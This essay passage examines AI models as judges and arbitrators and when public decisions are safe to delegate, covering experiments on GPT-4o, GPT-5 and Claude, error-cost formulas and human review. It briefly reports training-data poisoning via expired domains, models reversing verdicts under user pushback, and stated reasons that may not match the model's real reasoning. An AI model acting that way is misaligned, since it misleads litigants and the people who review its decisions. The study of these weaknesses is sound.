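American judges have started using general chatbots too. Surveys suggest that most federal judges use AI tools in some way, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. Kevin Newsom, an appeals judge, asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, though the case was decided on other grounds.

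Using a model as a dictionary also gives people a reason to tamper with it. In Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, a speaker cites research by Google computer scientists that found someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains. An appeal court raised a different objection. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the court responded to a trial judge's newspaper interview about using AI by repeating a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

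### Giving models the cases that judges decided

Several experiments have tested how language models judge. Nearly all the models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so their failures are better evidence of what to test in current models than of what current models can't do.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The case came from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower court ruling that followed or departed from precedent. The ruling should be upheld more often when it followed precedent if precedent matters to the decision-maker, and the outcome should change with the description of the defendant, even though the law is the same, if sympathy matters.

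Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment decided much as the model did. The researchers tried several ways of making the model more like the judges, including explicitly instructing it to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

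Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared the newer GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case involved a passenger injured in a car accident while riding with a friend. The court had to decide which state's law applied. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might require the law of the place where the accident happened, while a standard might require the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute.

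GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges made errors even when they had a clear rule. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to a passage from the paper quoted on Hacker News. An answer could count as correct only if the standard pointed clearly to one state, so GPT-5's perfect score doesn't show how it would handle the many cases that reach court because the standard doesn't settle them.

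Models do not always ignore legally irrelevant facts. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* tested GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent than human jurors and had a higher threshold for convicting, but they showed the same psychological biases. The results may differ from those in *Judge AI* partly because jurors decide what happened, whereas the appeal in that study was mainly about what the law required.

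*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could do an adjudicator's whole job by entering three of them in the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Candidates take a 50-question knowledge test and then write a judgment in 120 minutes. The models had access to a database of laws and rulings, and the official examiners marked their work. GPT-4.1 answered 74 percent of the knowledge questions correctly, and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, answered 70 percent correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 40 percent because usage limits allowed it to answer just 30 questions in time, 20 of them correctly.

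None of the models passed the written part. They cited the wrong provisions and argued weakly. GPT-4o also marked the written answers, but its marks often differed from the examiners', so a court could not have relied on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

GPT-4.1 did far better on narrow questions. On 101 real cases, it averaged 98.6 percent accuracy on yes-or-no questions about formal requirements, such as whether the person who filed the appeal had authority to do so. That suggests software could check the formalities while a person writes the judgment in the same case. However, only about 4 percent of the appeals in the data were late, so a program that called every appeal timely would be right 96 percent of the time. A court would need to know how many of the late appeals the software caught.

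### How easily can a good advocate sway a model?

A judge has to be open to persuasion, because a hearing is pointless if nothing the parties say can change the result. But a judge who always sides with the better speaker isn't exercising judgment. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, measured where models fall between these extremes.

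The experiment used 15 cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. Twenty judge set-ups, built from models mostly released in 2025, then received the facts and one argument from each side. Since each advocate was equally likely to argue for either party, each should have won about half the time before a judge that decided purely on the merits.

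Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the amount by which the better advocate's success rate exceeds 50 percent. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of n trials against each other, persuadability is |m₁ − m₂| / 2n. For example, if one wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, it is 50/200 = 0.25.

Every set-up was persuadable to some degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58 to about 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63 to 90 percent of the time. Advocates did slightly better when given the arguments lawyers had made in the real case, so legal content accounted for at least part of the effect.

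A model that is hard to persuade isn't necessarily independent. The smallest version of GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, was the hardest to persuade on average, but it changed its verdict in 58 percent of trials when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides. It apparently couldn't tell which argument was better.

For the other set-ups, swapping the order changed the verdict in 11 to 38 percent of trials. Some of these changes are random. With no arguments in the prompt, GPT-5.1 at low effort gave its more common answer 89 percent of the time. A model that varies this much would give different verdicts in roughly 11 to 20 percent of pairs of runs, and swapping the order changed this model's verdict in 14 percent of trials. But it makes little difference to the losing party whether the cause was the order of the arguments or chance. A court could run each hard case several times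 in both orders and send it to a person if the answers differed.

Some models also changed their earlier answers when a user argued against them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, set to reason at length, changed its verdict in only 11 percent of trials when it was given the facts together with a one-sided argument for the other party, but in 55 percent when it was given its own earlier verdict followed by the same kind of argument. This matters for any procedure that lets parties respond to a draft, such as the AAA's, which asks them to correct the software's analysis. Giving the model both sides' arguments at the same time offers some protection.

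### Rules, standards and mercy

A speed limit of 45 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, and a judge or jury has to work out what it requires in the circumstances. Rules are predictable but can produce bad results in cases their authors didn't foresee. Standards can fit those cases better, though people find it harder to know in advance what the law requires.

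*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared how 500 people and 26 models applied standards in 25 questions, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, as the models did, and the rest gave an ideal amount. The models' answers usually fell within the human range but varied much less on most questions. Almost all the models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice, treating the standard as if it were a rule.

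On some questions, the models also favoured governments and companies more than people did.

| What is a reasonable amount? | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
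| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

This need not be a political bias, because the models may have been repeating numbers from the law, which most of the people surveyed probably didn't know. American immigration law sets 90 days for removing someone after a final order, and many states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. The researchers also told the models to answer without reasoning and gave them no facts about a particular case, whereas a court would have both. Still, a jury's sense of what is reasonable is supposed to come partly from the community, and a model that answers from statutes would leave that out.

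These results make it hard to say whether a model that follows the law more strictly than judges do is a better judge. Posner and Saran (2025) suggest in the introduction to *Judge AI* that the answer depends less on progress in AI than on what judges are for, which legal scholars have debated for centuries. In his 2026 lecture, Posner asked whether anyone would want law students to be judges. Experienced judges may depart from the rules because they have learned when rules produce injustice.

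There is also a good case for the model. In the war crimes appeal, the defendant's character had no legal bearing. Judges who are gentler with a likeable defendant are, by comparison, harsher with an unlikeable one whose legal position is the same, and across many cases this can look like prejudice. Posner and Saran (2025) had Claude summarise their study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, and the draft suggested that AI could be valuable where emotion might cloud a judge's view. They kept the sentence but added that they doubted there were many such cases.

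Whether sympathy should affect a ruling depends largely on whether the law gives the judge discretion. If the only issue is whether an appeal was late, sympathy is a source of error. But in sentencing, the law usually requires the judge to consider the offender's circumstances, so a model that dismissed them would misapply the law. *Judge AI* did not test this kind of decision, because sympathy had no proper place in the case it used.

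*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, involving rape and violence, with those of 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied significantly less, which is an advantage for defendants whose sentence would otherwise depend on which judge they got. But two cases are too few to show whether the models would distinguish properly between offenders whose circumstances differ.

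### What consent can justify

Two building companies that choose the AI arbitrator accept the risk of a worse decision in exchange for a cheaper and faster one. If the software makes a mistake, the loss falls on a company that agreed to use it. Arbitration has always worked this way. Parties may, for example, choose an engineer instead of a lawyer to decide their case. Consent can therefore justify using an AI arbitrator before anyone has shown that it is as good as a human one, provided the parties know what they are choosing and could have chosen otherwise.

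Those conditions are harder to meet outside business. The AAA expects to extend its system to areas such as consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government. Companies often put arbitration clauses in standard contracts that customers or employees must accept or refuse as a whole. If such a clause also named an AI arbitrator, they would be agreeing to it before any dispute existed, and probably without reading it. Asking each side again once a dispute begins would make the choice more genuine.

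Even then, the two sides would not be equally equipped. A company with thousands of similar disputes can learn which arguments work on the software and can pay for the best model to write them. A customer will probably use the software only once. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the weakest advocate was GPT-4o, a model that many people had used as their everyday chatbot.

In a criminal case, the state brings the charge and the defendant can't choose the court. Courts that use risk scores for bail and sentencing generally don't ask defendants for permission either. Courts could offer defendants a choice between a human judge and a machine, but someone held in jail until trial might accept any procedure that promised a quick result. The public also has an interest in how courts convict people. In American federal courts, a defendant who wants to give up a jury trial needs the prosecution's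 consent and the judge's approval.

Most civil courts and tribunals also act without the consent of one side. A person who receives a claim through British Columbia's tribunal may lose by default if they ignore it. The tribunal's authority comes from a law passed by the province's elected legislature, so the legislature would also have to decide whether to let software rule on those claims, even if the people who brought them agreed to it.

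### Judgments that bind everyone

Consent also covers only the people who give it. An arbitration award normally binds the two parties and is often confidential. An appeal court's judgment also determines how lower courts decide similar cases, so it binds people who never took part. The Air Canada ruling attracted worldwide attention, but it did not bind other courts, because Civil Resolution Tribunal decisions don't set precedents.

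Following precedent strictly is therefore right for some courts but can be a mistake for others. In 1951 a federal trial court in Kansas found that segregated schools harmed black children, but it ruled for the school board because the Supreme Court had upheld segregation in 1896. Three years later, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court reversed the trial court's ruling. A model that always followed precedent would have reached the same decision as the trial court. But the Supreme Court had to decide whether to keep the precedent, and no earlier case could settle that.

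Models are also least stable on the cases that produce precedents. Suttle and Lillis chose cases that had divided appeal judges, and a different argument, or the same arguments in a different order, often changed the model's verdict. An unstable verdict in a small claim harms one party, but one that sets a precedent could change the law for everyone until a court or legislature corrected it. Posner said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Human judges can be inconsistent too, but appeal courts usually sit in panels and publish their dissents, so later courts can see that a question was close.

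The reasons behind a precedent also matter, because later judges have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to new facts. Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its decision. He sees a similar gap between how human judges justify their decisions in public and how they reach them. Models learn from the published justifications, so they may reproduce that public reasoning without the experience that guides judges in practice.

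Private AI arbitration could affect precedent even if no court used a machine to decide a case. If most small construction disputes moved to arbitration, judges would have fewer chances to rule on new kinds of contract or building material. The software would keep drafting awards based on earlier arbitrators' decisions. Gorer warns that if those decisions consistently favoured certain clauses or industry practices, the software could repeat the pattern without anyone re-examining it. Outsiders would find this hard to check because many of the awards are confidential.

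## Which properties make a decision safe to delegate?

A machine that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces can still do more harm if a smaller share of its mistakes is corrected. Suppose a city's housing benefit office gets 5 percent of its decisions wrong but catches and corrects 70 percent of those mistakes, because claimants can talk to a caseworker. A machine would get only 2 percent of decisions wrong, but claimants would have to appeal through a website, and the city would correct only 20 percent of the mistakes. A corrected mistake costs £100 in staff time and late payments. An uncorrected one costs £5,000, because some claimants fall into debt or lose their homes. Over 1,000 decisions, the office's mistakes would cost £78,500 and the machine's would cost £80,400.

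Let e be the error rate, q the chance that someone catches and corrects an error, c the cost of a corrected error and H the cost of an uncorrected one. The expected loss per case is e[qc + (1 − q)H]. For the machine, this is 0.02 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5,000) = £80.40. For the office, it is 0.05 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 5,000) = £78.50. In a million cases, the machine would make 20,000 errors, of which 16,000 would go uncorrected, and the office would make 50,000, of which 15,000 would go uncorrected.

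The machine's loss would match the office's if the city caught only 22 percent of the machine's mistakes, and would fall to £31.40 if it caught 70 percent. The formula leaves out running costs. If each decision costs £40 in the office and £2 by machine, the machine is cheaper overall, but taxpayers get the savings while claimants bear the losses.

Reversibility affects c and H, measurability determines whether anyone knows e, and contestability accounts for much of q. People also have to agree on the objective before they can say what counts as an error. The formula gives only an average, which can be badly misleading if errors are not independent.

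### Reversibility

Reversibility is how far, how fast and how cheaply someone can undo a wrong decision and its effects. The effects are usually harder to undo than the decision. A council that wrongly refuses someone a Blue Badge parking permit can issue one later, but it can't give back the months the applicant spent at home. An agency could measure reversibility by following a sample of people who won their appeals and recording how long they waited, what they lost meanwhile and how much of it they got back. It should examine wrong approvals separately, because they range from a parking permit that a council can withdraw to a pilot's licence that could lead to a crash.

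Economists can calculate the value of postponing an irreversible step. The method comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it in a simple form. In this version, someone can develop or preserve a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and its future benefits are uncertain until the second period begins.

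The same reasoning applies to a city that could replace its caseworkers with a machine but would find it almost impossible to rehire them. Suppose that after the first year the machine would be worth £10 million more than the office if it works well and £6 million less if it works badly, with equal probability. Committing now is worth £2 million on average. If the city waits and learns whether the machine works well, it will adopt only a good one, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = £5 million on average. The difference of £3 million is the option value. If X is the uncertain future value of switching, the option value is the average of max(X, 0) minus max(average of X, 0), which is never negative. The city should wait unless the machine would be worth over £3 million more than the office in its first year.

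Waiting has this value only if the city learns something from it, as Fisher stresses. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption often fails for software. A city that only waits will learn little about how the software would handle its own claimants. To find out, it has to run the software, either on a small share of cases or alongside the caseworkers without acting on its answers.

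A trial keeps the option open only if the city can still go back. The OECD notes that spending can be irreversible too, for example when a company buys equipment with only one use. A city that dismisses its caseworkers at the start of a trial, or signs a ten-year contract, has already made much of the commitment. Láncos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, relates this problem to a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, nobody can predict its effects well enough to regulate it, and by the time the effects are clear, it may be too entrenched to change easily. Collingridge advised making decisions that are "highly corrigible" and choosing systems that are easy to control.

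### Measurability

Measurability is how well an observer can tell, soon enough to matter, whether a decision was right. Without it, the city could not know its machine was wrong in 2 percent of cases. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes mass decision-making as a statistical system whose rates of error and bias an agency can estimate from samples and appeals. Random samples are the better source, because people who never learn of a decision don't appeal it. If experts recheck 1,000 random cases and find 20 mistakes, the true error rate is probably between about 1.1 and 2.9 percent.

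At least two experts should decide each test case without seeing the machine's answers. If they disagree in 15 percent of cases, nobody can establish that the machine is wrong in only 2 percent. Their rate of disagreement is therefore a useful guide to how precisely errors in that kind of decision can be measured.

Some outputs have no independent check. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, contrasts software that classifies a mole as cancerous with software that classifies a job applicant as a "good candidate". A biopsy can show that the mole classification was wrong. Even if the applicant is hired and does well, the company may have rejected someone better, and hiring committees can reasonably disagree about which qualities matter. Some outputs can also be checked by their consequences, as in a game. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, people thought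 one of its moves was odd or bad, but the rest of the game showed that it was brilliant. Few public decisions end in such a clear win or loss.

In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), Robbins argues that people should never delegate evaluations to machines, because nobody can test how well a machine evaluates. Robbins adds that machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires, that they should not be in a position to change human values, and that people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI cannot provide.

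The argument about testing is not enough to rule out machines, because nobody can test a hiring committee's evaluations against the truth either. The argument about considerations is stronger. A committee member can defend the weight they gave to an applicant's experience, and colleagues can reject their reasons. A language model can also write a defence, but that defence may not describe how the model reached its answer. An agency can often divide the decision. For example, software could check whether applicants for a nursing post hold a licence, and people could judge which licensed nurse is best.

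Rewarding the measured part of a job can make the rest of it worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Suppose a teacher can work on basic skills, which the test measures, or curiosity, which it doesn't. If both are equally tiring to teach and only basic skills earn a bonus, the teacher gains by spending every hour on basic skills. A fixed salary can therefore be better than a bonus, even when the test measures basic skills accurately. In general, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding another task that competes with it for the same person's attention.

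An optimiser will give up any amount of something its objective leaves out for a small gain in something the objective includes. For example, a program designed to schedule as many home-care visits as possible each day would make every visit as short as the rules allow, and the records would show an improvement.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another. That supports giving software the income checks and leaving a caseworker to judge whether a claimant is coping. But people often do the second task while doing the first. A caseworker who goes through a claimant's payslips may notice that the claimant is confused or frightened, and would lose that chance if software read the payslips.

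The problem gets worse when a private company runs the service. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines services whose quality no contract can fully specify, with prisons as the main example. A contractor who finds a way to cut costs keeps the savings and doesn't bear the harm from lower quality. Suppose that hiring cheaper guards saves £100,000 a year but leads to violence that costs prisoners and the public £80,000, and that planning and making the change costs the contractor £30,000. The contractor gains £70,000, while society loses £10,000. A public employee would need the government's approval for the change and would receive only part of any benefit, so they have less reason to look for either savings or real improvements. Hart and colleagues find that contractors can deliver either higher or lower quality. The case for keeping a service in-house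 is strongest where cost-cutting does most damage to quality.

Automating a decision and contracting it out are separate choices, although governments often make them together. A contract for benefits software can specify its speed and its accuracy on a test set, but it can hardly specify how well the software should handle a letter nobody foresaw. If the vendor may change the software without approval, it can save money by switching to a cheaper model that passes the same test but handles such letters worse. A government can reduce this risk by keeping the right to approve changes, even if a private company wrote the code.

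### Contestability

Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, divides it into a challenge that people can bring in practice, an impartial review, and effective redress. A process can be reasonably good at each stage and still correct few mistakes. Suppose that 90 percent of the claimants who suffer a mistake receive the letter, 60 percent of those realise that it is wrong, and half of these appeal. The reviewer finds 80 percent of the mistakes in the appealed cases, and the office carries out 95 percent of the reviewer's orders. Then q, the share of mistakes that are corrected, is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 21 percent, which is close to the figure for the city's machine.

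Measuring each stage shows where to improve the process. If everyone who recognised a mistake appealed, q would double to 41 percent. Reviewers who never missed a mistake would raise it only to 26 percent. Appeal records include only people who reached the third stage, so to collect these figures an agency has to find mistakes through random samples and then ask the people affected what they did.

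Explanations help some claimants more than others. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) uses an older distinction between nominal and effective transparency. However much an agency publishes about its system, the transparency is only nominal if the people affected can't understand the information or act on it. A claimant who earned £1,100 can dispute a letter that gives their recorded earnings as £1,400 and the limit as £1,200, but a letter that reports a risk score of 0.61 gives them no fact to dispute.

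Tools that explain a machine-learning model's outputs don't fully solve this. Robbins compares them to a translator from a language nobody else can read. The explanation may sound sensible, but nobody can check it against the original. Seeing the facts and the rule is usually more useful to a claimant than an account of the model's reasoning, provided the decision really rests on that rule.

Hungary's automated speeding fines are a good example of a contestable decision. According to Láncos, the notice must disclose that the decision was automated, and the driver can ask the authority to examine the case in a full procedure. Drivers usually know where they were and who was driving, so they have a fair chance of recognising a mistake. But someone whom a model has ranked 400th for a subsidised flat doesn't know who the other applicants are and can't tell whether the ranking is correct.

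A right of appeal also does nothing about mistakes that favour the recipient, since nobody appeals against a payment they wanted. An appeal that helps only the person who brings it may leave a faulty rule in place, as happened with Robodebt. Abiri therefore argues for remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule.

### Agreement on the objective

An error rate is meaningful only if people agree on what the decision should achieve. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, point out that machine-learning software needs a mathematically defined objective. Someone has to turn a vague goal such as fairness into a formula, for instance by requiring that successful applicants have the same racial mix as all applicants, and decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. They think a precise formula could make officials more accountable than they are now, because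 American courts have accepted goals as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity" when Congress hands power to an agency.

A precise formula doesn't always reflect agreement, because an engineer can choose one that nobody else has discussed. Its output will then look like a technical finding. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* calls this "values laundering". Language models make it easier to skip the discussion, because a model can apply a word such as "reasonable" to thousands of cases without anyone defining it.

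One way to measure agreement is to run the software with each weight that people seriously defend and compare the results. Suppose a city has 100 home-insulation grants for 1,000 households, and residents disagree about whether illness should count twice or four times as much as low income. If the same 97 households get a grant under either weight, the disagreement hardly matters. If only 55 do, whoever chooses the weight decides who gets the other 45 grants.

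Agreement can be shallow, since people who all want to help "those in greatest need" may have different households in mind. Asking them to rank real cases whose facts are not in dispute will reveal this. Agreement can also be unjust. Most residents might agree that recent arrivals should come last, and a machine could apply that rule very accurately.

### Independence of errors

Errors are independent if a mistake in one case does not make the same mistake more likely in others. Expected loss is the same whether or not errors are independent, so it can hide the difference between a steady rate of mistakes and a disastrous number at once.

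Suppose the city's machine becomes a national system that decides a million cases a year, and each decision has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the number of wrong decisions will almost always be between 19,700 and 20,300. Suppose instead that the software has a 2 percent chance of containing a fault that makes every decision wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. The average is still 20,000 wrong decisions and the expected loss is still £80.40 a case, but there is a 1 in 50 chance of a million wrong decisions and a loss of £4.02 billion.

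Most shared faults produce only partly correlated errors. If each of n cases has an error rate of e, and the errors in any two cases have a correlation of r, the variance of the number of errors is ne(1 − e)[1 + (n − 1)r]. With a million cases, an error rate of 2% and independent errors, the standard deviation is 140. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to about 14,000. A pilot of a few hundred cases would probably not reveal such a small correlation.

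A shared fault may also affect only one group. Suppose 20,000 of the million claimants have two part-time jobs, and the software always counts their income twice. It is 98 percent accurate overall, even though it gets every one of their claims wrong. An overall error rate won't reveal such faults, so an agency has to sort the errors from its samples by type of claimant, date and software version.

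If the agency does look for errors, a shared error can be easier to repair than scattered ones. Coglianese and Lai argue that correcting one algorithm may be easier than retraining many officials. If the agency discovered the double counting after a month, it would have about 1,700 cases to reopen and could find them with a simple search of its records. After four years it would have 80,000, and many of those people would already have been harmed. Correcting a shared error through individual appeals is slow. If a fault produced 200,000 appeals and the tribunal could hear 50,000 a year, the last claimant would wait four years.

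Human errors are not fully independent either. Officials share training and guidance, and Michigan's staff averaged wages just as the computer did. Independence is also not always good for the claimant. Coglianese and Lai cite evidence that decisions on American disability claims differ markedly from one official to another. Those differences are unfair, and no single correction would remove them.

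### Tests that courts and scholars already use

American courts have weighed similar factors since 1976. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court considered whether the government could stop a man's disability benefit before giving him a hearing. It weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. The private interest corresponds roughly to H, the risk to e, and the value of a safeguard largely to a rise in q. For the city's machine, raising q from 20 to 30 percent would save 0.02 × 0.1 × 4,900 = £9.80 a case, so a safeguard that did this would be worth having if it cost less than that per case.

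Coglianese and Lai think automated decisions would probably pass the *Mathews* test "quite easily" if they reduced errors and were more efficient. The city's machine meets both conditions but still causes a greater loss than the office. A court applying the test would therefore need to know how many mistakes remain and how many of them someone corrects.

Coglianese and Lai propose a test for public officials. Before automating a task, an agency needs money and expertise, a precise goal, plenty of data, and data that resemble the cases the system will decide. If it has these, it should compare the system with current practice, since people also make mistakes. Coglianese and Lai cite research suggesting that algorithms could reduce the jailing of defendants awaiting trial by up to 42 percent with no increase in crime. The four preconditions show only that a machine can do the task. The agency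 considers the harm from mistakes when it makes the comparison, and it might accept a few more errors in sorting letters but not in spotting dangers on an oil rig.

Similar questions arose when governments made central banks independent. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for delegating decisions to independent agencies. The legislature must be able to set a clear goal and monitor progress towards it, society's preferences must be fairly settled, and the agency must not have to make major choices about values or who gains and who loses.

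Tucker also wants delegation to solve a commitment problem, such as a government's temptation to cut interest rates before an election. An independent central bank can solve that problem only if politicians can't easily overrule it, which is a reason to make the delegation hard to revoke. Benefit claims and parking permits rarely involve a commitment problem, so a legislature that automates them loses little by keeping the power to switch the system off.

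In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini compare an elected politician, who wants to win the next election, with a bureaucrat, who wants to appear competent. In their model, the bureaucrat is the better choice for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort. For redistribution, the better choice depends on what instructions the bureaucrat can be given. The model does not fit AI systems well, because they have no elections to win or careers to protect. The company that supplies the system does have something to gain, and it more closely resembles the contractor in Hart and colleagues' account.

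*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* sorts agencies' work into three types. It predicts that AI will most improve high-volume decisions with little discretion, such as benefit claims and permits, by processing applications, flagging unusual cases and explaining the results. In technical rule-making, AI should make expert judgment easier to check without replacing it. A recent revision of a single number, the American limit on fine particles in the air, took three years and drew 700,000 comments. When a decision depends on how to weigh conflicting values, AI should show who would win and lose under each option and leave the choice to people.

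This typology is a good guide to measurability and agreement on the objective, but high-volume decisions with little discretion differ greatly in how much harm a mistake does. A parking permit and the right to stay in a country may both depend on whether an applicant meets a list of conditions. An applicant wrongly refused the permit has to walk further, but one wrongly refused the right to stay may be deported before anyone finds the mistake.

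### Institutions can create these properties

Institutions can change each of these properties. An appeal route that raised q from 20 to 70 percent would make the city's machine much better than the office instead of slightly worse. A trial can limit the damage from a shared fault. If the national system decided only 1 percent of cases at first, a fault that made every decision wrong would affect 10,000 people instead of a million. People who favour wide delegation can therefore answer many objections by building the missing institution.

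The institution has to last as long as the delegation. A trial provides evidence only about the software version the agency tested. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that an update that in effect amends the rule should go through a new public process, and that agencies should keep a dossier of each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Success can also weaken the safeguards. If a machine is usually right, few people appeal, the appeals office looks like a waste of money, and the caseworkers who could take over find other jobs. A legislature could guard against this by making the machine's authority lapse if its sampled error rate rises above a set level or appeals take too long.

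A decision can be legally reversible and still cause harm that reversing it does not repair. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop George Eldridge's benefit before holding a hearing, partly because he would receive back payments if he won. Justice William Brennan's dissent pointed out that the family had meanwhile lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed. Back payments would replace the lost money but might not get the house back.

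Eviction is the clearest example of a decision that can be reversed on paper but does nearly as much harm as it would if no appeal existed. Suppose a tenant loses their home because software misread the rent records, and wins an appeal three months later. A court can declare the eviction wrong and award compensation, but by then another family may live in the flat, the tenant's children may have changed schools, and the tenant may have lost a job while looking for somewhere to sleep.

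Postponing the eviction until the appeal ends would protect tenants far more, because a wrong decision could be corrected before anyone lost their home. But if the tenant does owe rent, the landlord may lose another three months' rent and never recover it. This shifts some of the irreversible harm from tenants to landlords, and reducing it further would require a public fund to compensate landlords. Whether that is worth doing depends on how often the decisions are wrong, so the error rate needs to be measurable.

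The table scores six decisions in their usual form, assuming one system would make them all across a country. The scores are judgments, and "high" always means safer.

| Decision | Reversibility | Measurability | Contestability | Agreement on the objective | Independence of errors | Most useful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fining a driver caught by a speed camera | High | High | High | High | Medium | Test every camera regularly |
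| Renewing a parking badge on benefit points alone | High | High | Medium | High | Low | Recheck a random sample of refusals |
| Stopping a disability benefit | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Keep paying until the appeal ends |
| Evicting a tenant | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Postpone eviction until the appeal ends |
| Setting a limit on air pollution | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Have the legislature set a clearer goal |
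| Setting income tax rates | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low | None that is only procedural |

Independence is low for almost every decision because one system or number would apply to everyone, whereas a faulty speed camera affects only the drivers on its road. Adding up the scores in each row would be a mistake because a high score for one property may not make up for a low score for another. For example, perfect records of wrongful evictions would not return people to their homes.

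Setting income tax rates is the hardest of these decisions to make safe to delegate. A government can change the rates in the next budget, and better statistics might show sooner what the last change did. But voters disagree about how much a loss to a rich household should count against a gain to a poor one, and neither a trial run nor an appeals process can settle that disagreement.

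## Does a human signature keep the decision human?

Public bodies often answer objections to delegation by promising that a person will make the final decision. Under WISeR, a clinician must sign each refusal of Medicare treatment. Similarly, a human arbitrator signs the awards that the American Arbitration Association's software drafts. The signature makes these arrangements decision support rather than full automation, but it improves decisions only if the reviewer can tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

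Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and an official reviews them all. The official overturns 20 of the wrong recommendations but also 30 of the 950 correct ones. The office then makes 60 mistakes, compared with 50 if it had followed the software every time.

Let e be the software's error rate, s the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overturns, and f the share of correct ones that the reviewer overturns. The final error rate is e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f, so review reduces errors only if es > (1 − e)f. If the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one. If it is wrong in 1 percent, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely. As the software improves, reviewers therefore have to be better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones,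 but they have fewer mistakes to learn from.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype and question it when it doesn't, so a reviewer corrects more mistakes for some groups than for others.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm significantly more than the expert. This comparison can detect extra deference to software, but not excessive deference to advisers in general.

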